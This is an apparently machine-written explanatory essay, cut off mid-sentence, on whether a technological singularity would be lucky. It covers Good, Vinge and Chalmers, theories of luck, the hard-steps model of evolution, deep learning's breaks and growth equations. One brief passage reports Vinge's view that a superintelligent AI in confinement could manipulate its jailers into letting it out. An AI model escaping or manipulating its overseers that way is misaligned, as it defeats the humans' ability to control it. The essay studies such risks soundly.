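# Is transformative AI a matter of luck, and would a singularity be fortunate or catastrophic?

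## What do "singularity" and "luck" mean in this question?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history that would come when machines able to design better machines quickly raised intelligence far past the human level. The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument for it in the 1960s. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the name, and the philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument as separate premises that critics could challenge one at a time. People who discuss luck in this context ask whether such an event, or being alive to see it, would be an extraordinary coincidence. They also ask whether it would be good or bad luck, since it might cure every disease but might also end the human race.

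### Good's argument

The classic statement is a passage that Good published in 1965, which Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes and then unpacks. In steps, it runs like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than humans can.
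4. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine humans can design. Its own best design is better than that, and so better than itself.
5. The successor can repeat the step, and so can the successor's successor. Good's name for this was an "intelligence explosion".

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation omits this condition, but Vinge (1993) includes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

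Good had considered that condition six years earlier. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) described the same explosion and said it might end in a utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. Yet in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) said that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

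Good also thought someone would probably build one before 2000, which was wrong, but the five steps don't depend on a date. They also don't specify how much better each machine is than the last or how long each one takes to build, and a good deal depends on both.

### What Vinge and Chalmers added

Vinge was interested in what people can know about the world after the intelligence explosion. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running a "what if" in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would stand to us roughly as we stand to the lower animals, and at that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought superhuman intelligence could arise in computers, in large networks together with their users, through interfaces so close that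 the user becomes superhuman, or through biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

Vinge also rejected the comfortable reading of Good's conclusion. He argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He did not trust confinement either, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers has ample time to find helpful advice that also happens to let it out.

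Chalmers's first contribution was to notice that people use "singularity" in at least three senses. In a loose sense it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In what he takes to be the core sense it means Good's recursive explosion. In a strict sense it means that speed and intelligence go to infinity. His illustration of the strict sense is worth working through. Suppose a machine needs two years of subjective working time to build its successor, and the successor runs twice as fast and is 10% more intelligent. The first step takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the endless series has a finite sum:

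2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Ten generations in, the machines run about a thousand times faster and are 2.6 times as intelligent, and the four-year mark is less than two days away. A quantity that becomes infinite in finite time has a name of its own, a finite-time singularity. Chalmers doesn't expect a literal one, because physics sets limits, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near those limits. (Whether real research could follow such a curve at all depends on its growth equations.)

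Chalmers's main argument concerns the core sense. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His three premises are that there will be AI; that if there is AI, there will be AI+; and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He allows centuries for the first and decades for each of the others. He qualifies all three with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build more intelligent ones, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. This qualification matters for luck because defeaters may or may not occur.

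The argument depends mainly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thinks this is the most promising assumption to challenge, and he describes how it could fail if a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded indefinitely, those gains bring intelligence to about 21% above where it started. There is no explosion in this case, even though every machine is better than its predecessor, as Good's fifth step requires.

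One could also doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. Chalmers replies that any self-amplifying capacity, such as programming ability, is enough for an explosion. Which other capacities would rise with it is then an open question. He thinks scientific ability is more likely to do so than happiness, which is some reason not to read "explosion" as "improvement".

### Transformative AI, intelligence explosion, singularity

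In *The singularity*, Chalmers (2012) treats "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as names for the same thing. For questions of probability, it helps to distinguish them and add a weaker term.

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, however it is developed. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. The *singularity* is the historical break that an intelligence explosion would bring.

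Transformative AI doesn't require an intelligence explosion, since AI could remake the economy over fifty years while people still did the research. An explosion could also happen without a singularity if it hit a physical or economic limit after some months and left ordinary life recognisable. A singularity requires an explosion by definition, so it can't be more probable than one. An argument that transformative AI is nearly certain doesn't establish how likely either one is.

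### Three accounts of luck

Philosophers mostly analyse what it is for an event to be lucky *for* someone, and they use "lucky" for bad luck as well as good. Nearly all of them include a significance condition, which requires that the event matter to the person, but they disagree about what else luck requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luck* illustrates the condition with a nuclear explosion, which is bad luck for whoever is nearby but not luck for anyone if it happens at the other end of the galaxy. One event can be both good and bad luck for the same person. Losing your keys and spending the night outdoors may give you a cold but also save you from an explosion in your flat.

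**Improbability.** Rescher, in *Luck Theory*, measures luck by the gap between what it was reasonable to expect and what happened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his formula, in which S is the value of the event E to the person:

Luck = S × (1 − Prob[E]).

Winning a million dollars at odds of one in a million scores 999,999, while winning it on a coin toss scores 500,000. A negative score (S) means bad luck. The score depends on whose probability is used. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 1% chance must call it about ten times as lucky (or unlucky) as someone who gives it 90%, even if they agree on its value.

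A standard counterexample to the view that luck requires improbability is a case of bad luck that was likely. Five hundred assassins pursue a fugitive who is so skilled that each has only a 1% chance of killing him. The chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%, yet if one succeeds by a fluke, it seems right to call the fugitive unlucky.

**Modal fragility.** In *Anti-luck epistemology and pragmatic encroachment*, Pritchard (2020) counts an event as lucky if it happens in the actual world but could easily not have happened. More precisely, it fails to happen in close possible worlds, which differ only slightly from ours and share the relevant initial conditions. The closer those worlds are, the luckier the event. For example, you are luckier if a sniper's bullet misses you by inches than if it misses by several feet. Pritchard once also required the event to be significant, but has since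 dropped that condition, arguing that our lack of interest in an event explains why we don't call it lucky but has no bearing on whether it is.

Jennifer Lackey's hard case here is a robust coincidence. One person buries treasure, and another independently digs in the same spot to put in a plant. Both were so set on using that spot that the find would have happened in nearly every close possible world, yet it still looks lucky. Pritchard replies that the find is fortunate rather than lucky. Critics find this distinction strained because English speakers use the two words interchangeably.

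On the simplest account, a significant event is lucky for you if it is **beyond your control**. Many writers on moral luck, the puzzle of blaming people for what they didn't control, use this account. Levy (2019) argues in *Putting the Luck Back Into Moral Luck* that lack of control isn't enough. A driver who speeds down a high street on the day of a parade doesn't control whether she hits someone, but she is hardly *unlucky* if she does, because one should expect that from such driving. Levy therefore requires lack of control, modal fragility and significance. On his view, the more an event matters, the smaller the share of close possible worlds in which it has to fail to occur to count as lucky. Surviving a round of Russian roulette is lucky even though one survives in five worlds out of six.

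A lottery win, a sunrise and an archer's shot show where the accounts of luck differ. Pritchard's earlier paper *Achievements, Luck and Value* (2010) describes three versions of the shot by an archer called Archie. In the first, he aims well and hits the target. In the second, a freak gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. In the third, he hits cleanly, but a hidden forcefield protects every target except the one he happened to choose. Suppose he is a reliable shot and picks blindly among ten targets.

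| Event | Improbable? | Modally fragile? | Beyond control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery win | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sunrise | No | No | Yes |
| Archie's plain hit | No | No | No |
| Hit saved by two gusts | Not before he shoots; yes after the first gust | Yes | Yes, after the first gust |
| Hit on the only open target | Yes, one in ten | Only if his choice of target could vary | The shot no, the open target yes |

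The sunrise is a problem for the control account. Wayne Riggs replies that an event beyond our control isn't lucky if we have successfully exploited it for our own purposes, as people do with daylight. Archie's two odd shots are more instructive. Pritchard gives him full credit for hitting the open target and none for the hit that depended on the gusts. Archie's skill still explains the hit in the forcefield case, where the luck is in his surroundings, but in the gust case luck comes between his skill and the result.

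There is no settled account of luck. *An account of luck fortune and fate* (2026) calls the existing accounts deeply flawed and proposes a hybrid based on whether skill produced the event. It seems wiser here to ask which account a given claim about luck relies on than to choose one account for every claim.

### What, exactly, would be lucky?

"We would be lucky to get a singularity" can mean that any of four things is lucky:

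- that the conditions for an intelligence explosion hold at all;
- that they hold in our lifetimes;
- that the circumstances favour a good result;
- that the result is good.

Whether the conditions hold depends partly on how hard it is to improve AI. That may be a fixed fact, the same in every close world, and if so, it isn't modally fragile, however surprising we find it. Steven Hales similarly argues that organisms seem lucky that the gravitational constant permits life, even though the probability of it having that value may have been 1. Defeaters such as a war or a ban, by contrast, could easily have happened or not happened, so their absence can be lucky on any of the accounts.

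When a person lives can also be a matter of luck, even though it is odd to say that a particular person born in 1990 might easily have lived in 1400. Levy's category of non-chancy luck covers significant states that a person doesn't control and that are uncommon in some relevant group, whether or not they could easily have been otherwise. Living through a singularity would qualify if few humans ever do, so whether it counts as this kind of luck depends on which group one compares oneself with.

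Favourable circumstances resemble the missing forcefield. If alignment (the task of making AI systems pursue what their developers or humanity intend) turned out to be easy, developers would be lucky in their circumstances, but careful ones could still deserve credit for succeeding. A good result despite carelessness would be more like the second gust of wind. The four also differ in how much people can control them. Nobody controls how hard AI research is. Vinge thought that nobody could prevent a singularity if one was possible, but that people could set the initial conditions, as a small push can start an avalanche one way or another.

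The conditions and their timing can be flukes whether or not anyone welcomes them. We can say that astronomers discovered Pluto "by luck" without implying that this was good for anybody. But calling circumstances "favourable" or a result "good" is already a value judgment. In Rescher's formula, the probability affects only the size of the luck, and S alone determines whether it is good or bad. So no argument about improbability can show that a singularity would be *good* luck without a judgment that the outcome is good for someone in particular. A company can be unlucky to miss its revenue target while the workers on its assembly line lose nothing, and a singularity could similarly be good or bad luck for humanity but not for some of the individual people in it.

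### Evidence that only observers can have

Judging improbability is complicated because we can only observe a world that contains observers. However rarely intelligent life arises, everyone who looks around will find that it arose on their own planet. This bias in our evidence is called an *observation selection effect*, and there are two main rules for correcting it.

Suppose a laboratory tosses a fair coin. It creates one person, in room 1, if the coin lands heads, and ten people, one in each of rooms 1 to 10, if it lands tails. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing the set-up but not your room number or how the coin landed. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

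The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) is that you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all the actual observers in your *reference class*, the set of observers among whom you count yourself. At least one such observer exists whether the coin lands heads or tails, so waking up is no evidence either way and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) is that you should favour hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers that would exist if they were true. There are ten times as many observers if the coin lands tails, so the probability of heads falls to 1/11.

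Now you learn that you are in room 1. That was certain on heads and had a 1 in 10 chance on tails, so the odds of heads rise tenfold under both rules. Under SSA they go from 1:1 to 10:1, so the probability of heads is 10/11. Under SIA they go from 1:10 to 1:1, so the probability is 1/2. If we read the room number as a place in history, the disagreement is over whether finding yourself early is a reason to expect few people later.

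Under SSA, the answer can depend entirely on the reference class. Suppose that on tails the occupants of rooms 2 to 10 are thinking machines, and you find that you are human. If machines belong in your class, SSA gives heads a probability of 10/11, as before. If they don't, each outcome contains exactly one member of the class, so you learn nothing about the coin from being human, and heads stays at 1/2. SIA gives 1/2 either way, but it also gives a theory with a trillion times more observers a trillion-to-one advantage before anyone has looked at any other evidence.

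## How much luck did it take to get as far as modern AI?

For modern AI to exist, evolution had to produce a species able to build computers, and members of that species had to find a method that worked and machines fast enough to run it. Both the evolutionary and the technical history include events that look like flukes. The evolutionary flukes may have been less likely than winning any lottery, while the technical ones were much smaller and mostly affected when modern AI arrived.

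### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out a coincidence. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun's steady phase lasts about 10 billion years. Biology sets the pace of evolution and nuclear physics sets the life of a star, so the two times could have differed a millionfold, and there is no obvious reason for them to be within a factor of about two of each other.

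Carter's explanation depends on how long evolution would take, on average, to produce intelligent observers if a planet stayed habitable forever. If that time were far shorter than a star's life, we should expect to find ourselves on a young Earth, and we don't. If the two times happened to be similar, the coincidence would remain unexplained. But if evolution typically needs far longer than a star's life, almost every planet runs out of time before observers appear, and the few that succeed usually do so late. Observers live only on those few planets, so they should expect to see roughly what we see. Carter concluded that intelligent life is rare and that reaching it takes one or more "hard steps".

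*Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) defines a hard step as a chance event that would happen given unlimited time but is unlikely in the time available. For example, you are likely to throw two sixes in a row if you have hundreds of throws, but not if you have only a dozen.

The model makes a prediction about dates. Suppose *n* hard steps must happen in order, each with a small constant chance per year. The probability of completing all of them by time *t* then grows as *tⁿ*. Among the planets that finish within the habitable period *τ*, the share that have finished by time *t* is (*t*/*τ*)*ⁿ*, and the average finishing time is

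*τ* × *n*/(*n* + 1).

The hard steps also tend to be evenly spaced, with about the same interval left over at the end. If the Earth stays habitable for 10 billion years, we arrived nearly halfway through, which fits a single hard step. Later climate models suggested that the brightening Sun will make the Earth too hot in about one billion years, not five. We would then have used about five-sixths of the habitable time, which fits five steps, though the expected scatter is so wide that Carter accepts anything from four to eight.

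The formula doesn't depend on how hard the steps are. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we look only at the attempts that succeed. In those attempts, the three hardest locks each take about 0.2 or 0.3 hours, and so would a lock that takes a million years on average. We might therefore be able to estimate from the fossil record how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

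In a Bayesian analysis, *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) showed that as the expected time for each step goes to infinity, the probability of seeing dates like Earth's (given that someone is there to see them) approaches a constant above zero. No set of dates can therefore rule out extreme improbability, and the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. They chose one that gives equal weight to every order of magnitude, with very high upper limits, and found that the expected times probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. They say a much more conservative prior would overturn this result, as would evidence that the steps happened earlier or more than once, or an explanation of the long delays that doesn't rely on rare chance events.

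The popular version of the argument skips the dates and multiplies. Longrich (2019), in *Evolution tells us we might be the only intelligent life*, an article for The Conversation, asks readers to imagine that intelligence needs seven innovations: life itself, photosynthesis, complex cells, sex, complex animals, skeletons and intelligence. If each has a 10% chance of evolving, the chance of all seven is

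0.1⁷ = 1 in 10 million.

If each of the seven innovations had a 1% chance, the chance of all seven would be 1 in 100 trillion. The arithmetic is correct if each percentage is the chance of that innovation given the earlier ones. But Longrich only supposes these percentages, and the result is extremely sensitive to them. At 50% each, the chance is 1 in 128. The Milky Way has more than 100 billion stars and perhaps as many planets. If all those planets were habitable, a 10% chance for each innovation would give about ten thousand intelligent species in our galaxy, while a 1% chance would make even one unlikely.

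Longrich thinks the percentages are low because each innovation happened only once and took a very long time. Both reasons are open to challenge.

### Improbable, or only late?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. Their first argument is that an innovation can look unique because other lineages that made it have died out without trace. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing separately about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If those species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know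 that it had happened twice.

An innovation can also happen only once because the first lineage to make it occupies the niche and outcompetes latecomers, or because it destroys the conditions it arose in. Life began in an atmosphere without oxygen, which photosynthesis later added. Humans may be another case, if our ancestors helped drive the other hominins to extinction.

A lack of oxygen may explain the long delay. Carter had written that it was hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed, but Mills and colleagues reply that geologists can easily think of this one. For roughly the first half of the Earth's history, the air contained almost no oxygen. Judging by the highest settlements people live in, humans need at least 53–59% of today's level, and an open fire needs about 88%. Oxygen reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, so the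 Earth has been fit for humans for only the last 9% or so of its history. On this view, we arrived late because the environment took so long to become suitable, and something like us may have been fairly likely after that.

They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires that the rise of oxygen was itself likely, since otherwise luck would still be needed, but in geology rather than biology. Carter had already noted in 2007 that oxygen came from living things, so its rise may have been the result of one of the hard steps.

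Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two ideas. Watson keeps the hard steps but adds waiting periods after them, during which the planet changes slowly and the next step can't yet occur. If the waiting periods add up to Δ, the average finishing time becomes

(*nτ* + Δ)/(*n* + 1).

If the window is 5.7 billion years and humans arrived 80% of the way through, the original formula gives four steps. Adding 1.5 billion years of waiting lowers this to about 2.7. One of these steps is the arrival of humans, and Watson's candidates for the others are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells.

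Astronomers may be able to settle some of this disagreement by using telescopes to look for planets whose atmospheres life has filled with oxygen. They will almost never find one if Watson is right, whereas Mills and colleagues' view implies that such atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

The list of candidate hard steps is also still changing. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that the two real obstacles were the genetic code and symbolic language. A code is useless without machinery to read it, and in living cells the code contains the instructions for building that machinery, so the two had to become established together. They conjecture that evolution can get through such a bottleneck only along a narrow path. This would explain why a step was hard, but they don't estimate its probability.

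### What our own existence can tell us

Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have both used evolution to argue that AI is feasible. They reason that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, engineers who know what they are looking for should manage it before long. Shulman and Bostrom examine a gap in this argument by comparing a scenario in which human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with one in which it evolves on one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both scenarios, every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, because of an observation selection effect.

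Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence therefore doesn't change the odds between the two scenarios. To learn anything, we need evidence that observers could have failed to find. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose echolocation is equally likely to exist on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. We could have existed without echolocating bats, so finding them on our planet makes the 100% hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the 1% hypothesis.

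The same reasoning applies to intelligence in animals that are not our ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive one another about where they have hidden food. None of this had to happen for us to be here, so it counts against the idea that getting from simple nervous systems to clever animals takes extraordinary luck.

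Research on bird brains has since strengthened the point. The pallium, the brain region that produces the neocortex in mammals, handles complex thought. According to the University of the Basque Country's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025), two studies in *Science* showed that the embryos of birds, reptiles and mammals build the pallium's circuits differently and from different types of cell. Ikerbasque, the Basque science foundation, notes that some of the neurons are nonetheless ancient and shared.

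Shared ancestry is one of the main limits on this evidence. All of these animals inherited neurons, and perhaps some obscure genetic mechanism that made later intelligence possible, from an ancestor that may have been very lucky. An octopus brain may also work in a way that can't scale up to human abilities, much as a chess program can't grow into a general intelligence. No other lineage has reached the human level, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following.

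Timing provides evidence about that last stretch. Under the hard-steps model, a planet has a probability of (*t*/*τ*)*ⁿ* of finishing as early as we did, where *t*/*τ* is the fraction of the window used and *n* is the number of hard steps. With about 80% of the window gone, this is 21% for seven steps and about 1% for twenty. So the model is consistent with a handful of extremely lucky events but not hundreds. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our line split from that of chimpanzees. That step could still be arbitrarily hard, but a long run of flukes in recent brain evolution looks very unlikely.

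SIA gives a much stronger answer. Easy evolution would produce about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, so SIA raises its odds by the same factor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who accepts SIA should still bet heavily on easy evolution even if all the other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one. But if intelligence evolved very quickly everywhere, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours with no sign of aliens, so SIA favours evolution that is fairly easy but slow. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence.

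A different objection to Carter concerns what counts as evidence. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) reports Whitmire's argument that we should ask how probable each hypothesis made life on Earth before it arose, ignoring our knowledge that it did. Life on Earth would then strongly support the view that life starts easily. I think the disagreement depends on how we describe the evidence. "Life arose on this planet" is far more probable if life starts easily, whereas "life arose somewhere" is close to certain either way if the universe is big enough.

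### Why unlikely ancestors don't make AI unlikely

Suppose Longrich's estimate of one in ten million is right, and a species like ours has an even chance of building advanced AI. Then the probability that a given habitable planet would produce advanced AI was 1 in 20 million before life began, but for us it is one half. The rarity of evolved intelligence matters a great deal when estimating the number of civilisations in the galaxy, but we already know that humans exist, so we shouldn't factor it into our own chance of building advanced AI.

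Evolution's luck could still matter indirectly, because if evolution needed enormous luck to find a workable design for intelligence, perhaps engineers do too. But most of the candidate hard steps, such as photosynthesis, complex cells and sex, have nothing to do with designing a mind. A computer runs on electricity and needs no metabolism. Engineers can also select for intelligence directly, while much of natural selection is driven by other pressures, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Even if Prokopenko and colleagues are right that symbolic language was one of the great obstacles, engineers didn't have to overcome it again, because people had already written an enormous amount of text for machines to learn from.

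AI would be much harder to reach if engineers had to replay evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate 10²⁵ neurons, roughly the number in all animals alive at once, through a billion years of evolution. To finish within a year, a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶, and they estimated that even another century of progress at the usual rate would not be enough without big savings from smarter search. The deep learning breakthrough that came in the same year as their paper ran on two graphics cards.

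### The lucky breaks of deep learning

Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. These networks are programs made of simple connected units, and they learn by adjusting the strength of the connections. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how unfashionable neural networks were in 2008 and how three separate projects came together to revive them.

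One piece of luck was a chip made for video games. A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs the same simple calculation on thousands of pixels at once. Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple calculations that a chip can do side by side, but nobody designed GPUs for that. *Close to the metal* (Rella, 2023) explains that, at first, scientists who wanted to use GPUs had to disguise their mathematics as instructions for shading an image. In 2006 the chipmaker Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its GPUs for any kind of calculation. Investors disliked the expense, and by the end of 2008 Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70%.

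Another was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began work on in 2007 and that grew to 14 million images. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". She and a student calculated that labelling the pictures with undergraduates' help would take more than 18 years. Then Li heard about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a new website for hiring people to do small online tasks, and the labelling took two years.

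The remaining ingredient was the persistence of Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on neural networks through decades of neglect. In 2012 his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever trained a network on ImageNet pictures using two Nvidia cards. The network, now called AlexNet, scored 85% on the main measure in the annual ImageNet contest, ten percentage points more than the previous year's winner. Its design closely resembled networks that Yann LeCun had built in the 1990s to read handwriting, but AlexNet had 60 million adjustable connections, compared with 60,000 in one of LeCun's.

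In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker says a research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for a long time. Most of their components had been around since the 1980s, but ordinary processors do calculations largely in sequence and were far too slow for big networks. The popular programming languages also suited rival approaches based on logical rules. Hooker worries that something similar is happening now to ideas that run badly on chips designed for today's networks.

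### The case that someone would have got there anyway

Hooker's argument is about which ideas succeed and when. It doesn't imply that AI itself was a fluke, and there are several reasons to think it wasn't.

Several people or companies independently invented some of the technology behind modern AI, so removing any one of them would have made little difference. Hooker counts three separate inventions of backpropagation, the standard method for training deep networks, between 1963 and 1988. ATI, Nvidia's main rival, launched a system for general computing on GPUs in 2006, the same year Nvidia announced CUDA.

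Computing also kept getting cheaper, whoever was in the lead. In 1998 Moravec extrapolated this trend and predicted that cheap machines would match the human brain's processing power in the 2020s. He also argued that AI performance tends to keep pace with the hardware available to researchers. He made this forecast before CUDA, ImageNet or AlexNet existed, yet AI did take off in the 2020s. I wouldn't put too much weight on one forecast, though. We remember it partly because it came out well, whereas Good's guess of a date before 2000 was wrong.

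Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued more generally in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computing had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on researchers' own understanding of a problem. If that's right, AI didn't depend on any particular clever idea, only on enough computing power and someone willing to use it. But Hooker's argument suggests that the methods that won were the ones that could exploit the chips people happened to have, and that a different general method might have won with different chips. We might then have had a different kind of AI, which could matter for safety, but it is hard to see why we would have had none.

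Cheaper computing wasn't inevitable either. Rella emphasises that Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, came true partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a target. But many competing firms pursued that target, so the trend didn't depend on any one of them.

### How long would each missing break have delayed AI?

Some rough numbers help to separate luck about *when* from luck about *whether*.

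**No GPUs.** This would probably have cost the most. Krizhevsky could train networks hundreds of times faster on his cards than on an ordinary processor. Shulman and Bostrom give 6.7 years as the time that ordinary computers recently took to become ten times as powerful, so the delay in years is about

6.7 × log₁₀(speed advantage).

An advantage of 100 times gives 13 years, and 500 times gives 18. AlexNet would then have arrived between about 2025 and 2030.

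This is probably too long, because anyone with enough money could have used more processors. In 2012 Google researchers trained a large network to recognise cats on 16,000 CPU cores. A year later, Hooker notes, another team did the same job with two CPU cores and four GPUs. But attempts in the 1980s and 1990s to build special chips for neural networks had failed because there was no mass market for them, so the money from gamers did make a difference. Still, that money was hardly a fluke, since several companies were selling graphics chips and it is hard to imagine a world much like ours in which nobody wants realistic video games.

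Without CUDA, I'd guess modern AI would have arrived one to three years later. ATI's system was available, and researchers could already use GPUs in the old, awkward way.

Without Mechanical Turk, Li's ImageNet project might have taken one lab's undergraduates until about 2025. Nine times as many people could have finished it in two years, so the main obstacle was money. The revival of neural networks also didn't depend entirely on images. In 2009, three years before AlexNet, Hinton's group used CUDA to train a network to recognise speech, and the results were good enough that he told a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards. It seems plausible that the lack of ImageNet would have delayed image recognition by a few years, and deep learning as a whole by less.

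**No AlexNet.** Perhaps a year or two. The design was old, the cards were in the shops, and the contest took place every year.

These delays would mostly have overlapped. Somebody would have had time to label the pictures while researchers waited for faster processors, so the total delay is closer to the longest single delay than to the sum of them all. With better luck, such as a mass market for parallel chips in 1990, neural networks might have taken off well before 2012.

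Luck plausibly moved the arrival of modern AI by a decade or so, perhaps two, which is enough to determine whether some people now alive will see its results. Preventing modern AI altogether would have taken a much bigger failure, such as computing permanently ceasing to get cheaper several decades ago, or large networks failing to learn much from large amounts of data. Many experts expected the networks to fail, but whether they can learn is a mathematical fact that is the same in every world close to ours. Their success was therefore surprising, but not lucky in Pritchard's sense.

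## What would make AI progress run away?

People did the research that produced modern AI. Progress would run away if AI systems took over that research and each advance brought the next one sooner. Better AI means more research gets done, but the remaining improvements are harder to find. A short equation shows how much depends on which of these effects is stronger.

### The growth equation

Let A be the level of AI technology. The usual starting point is

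dA/dt = kA^p.

The left side is the speed at which A rises, k is a positive constant, and A^p is A raised to the power p, the growth exponent. Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before.

| p | How A grows | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In a straight line | Twice as long |
| ½ | As the square of time | 1.4 times as long |
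| 1 | Exponentially | The same |
| 1.1 | To infinity in a finite time | 0.93 times as long |
| 2 | To infinity in a finite time | Half as long |

The case p = 2 is easy to solve. Rewrite the equation as dA/A² = k dt and add up both sides from a starting level A₀:

1/A₀ − 1/A = kt, so A = A₀/(1 − kA₀t).

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kA₀), where A becomes infinite. With A₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 per year, that happens after ten years. The first doubling takes five years. A reaches 4 after 7.5 years and 8 after 8.75, and it passes 1,000 less than four days before the ten-year mark.

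Any exponent p above 1 produces a singularity in finite time. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation with k and A₀ both set to 1. The singularity comes after 1 unit of time if p = 2, after 10 units if p = 1.1 and after 100 if p = 1.01. It disappears only when p reaches 1.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the p = 2 curve to two thousand years of world population data and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recalled the prediction in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* a month before the date, which has since passed uneventfully. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a sensible mechanism for the curve from a model by the economist Michael Kremer: more people have more ideas, and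 the resulting technology feeds more people. But population growth fell below the curve in the 1970s. Sandberg thinks such a model can describe growth well for a long time and still fail before it reaches infinity, because something it leaves out comes to dominate.

### Where the exponent comes from

So far p could be anything. To connect it to research, people who model AI progress mostly borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

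dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β).

L is the amount of research labour, and the constant δ measures how productive it is. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so each doubling of A takes longer than the last. Technology has nevertheless kept growing exponentially, which Jones attributes to growth in the population and, with it, the number of researchers.

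AI could supply the labour instead. Suppose AI systems can do research as well as people can, and let A measure how efficiently they use computing power. Doubling A then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If the stock of computing power is fixed at C,

L = CA.

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β).

Since δC^λ is constant, this is the growth equation again, with

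p = 1 + λ − β.

When A doubles, the AI workforce doubles, and research goes 2^λ times as fast. But the next doubling takes 2^β times as much work. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is bigger than β, that is, if λ/β is above 1.

That fraction is the returns ratio, r. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, because under steady exponential growth in labour, Jones's equation makes A rise in proportion to L^(λ/β). The two quantities are connected by

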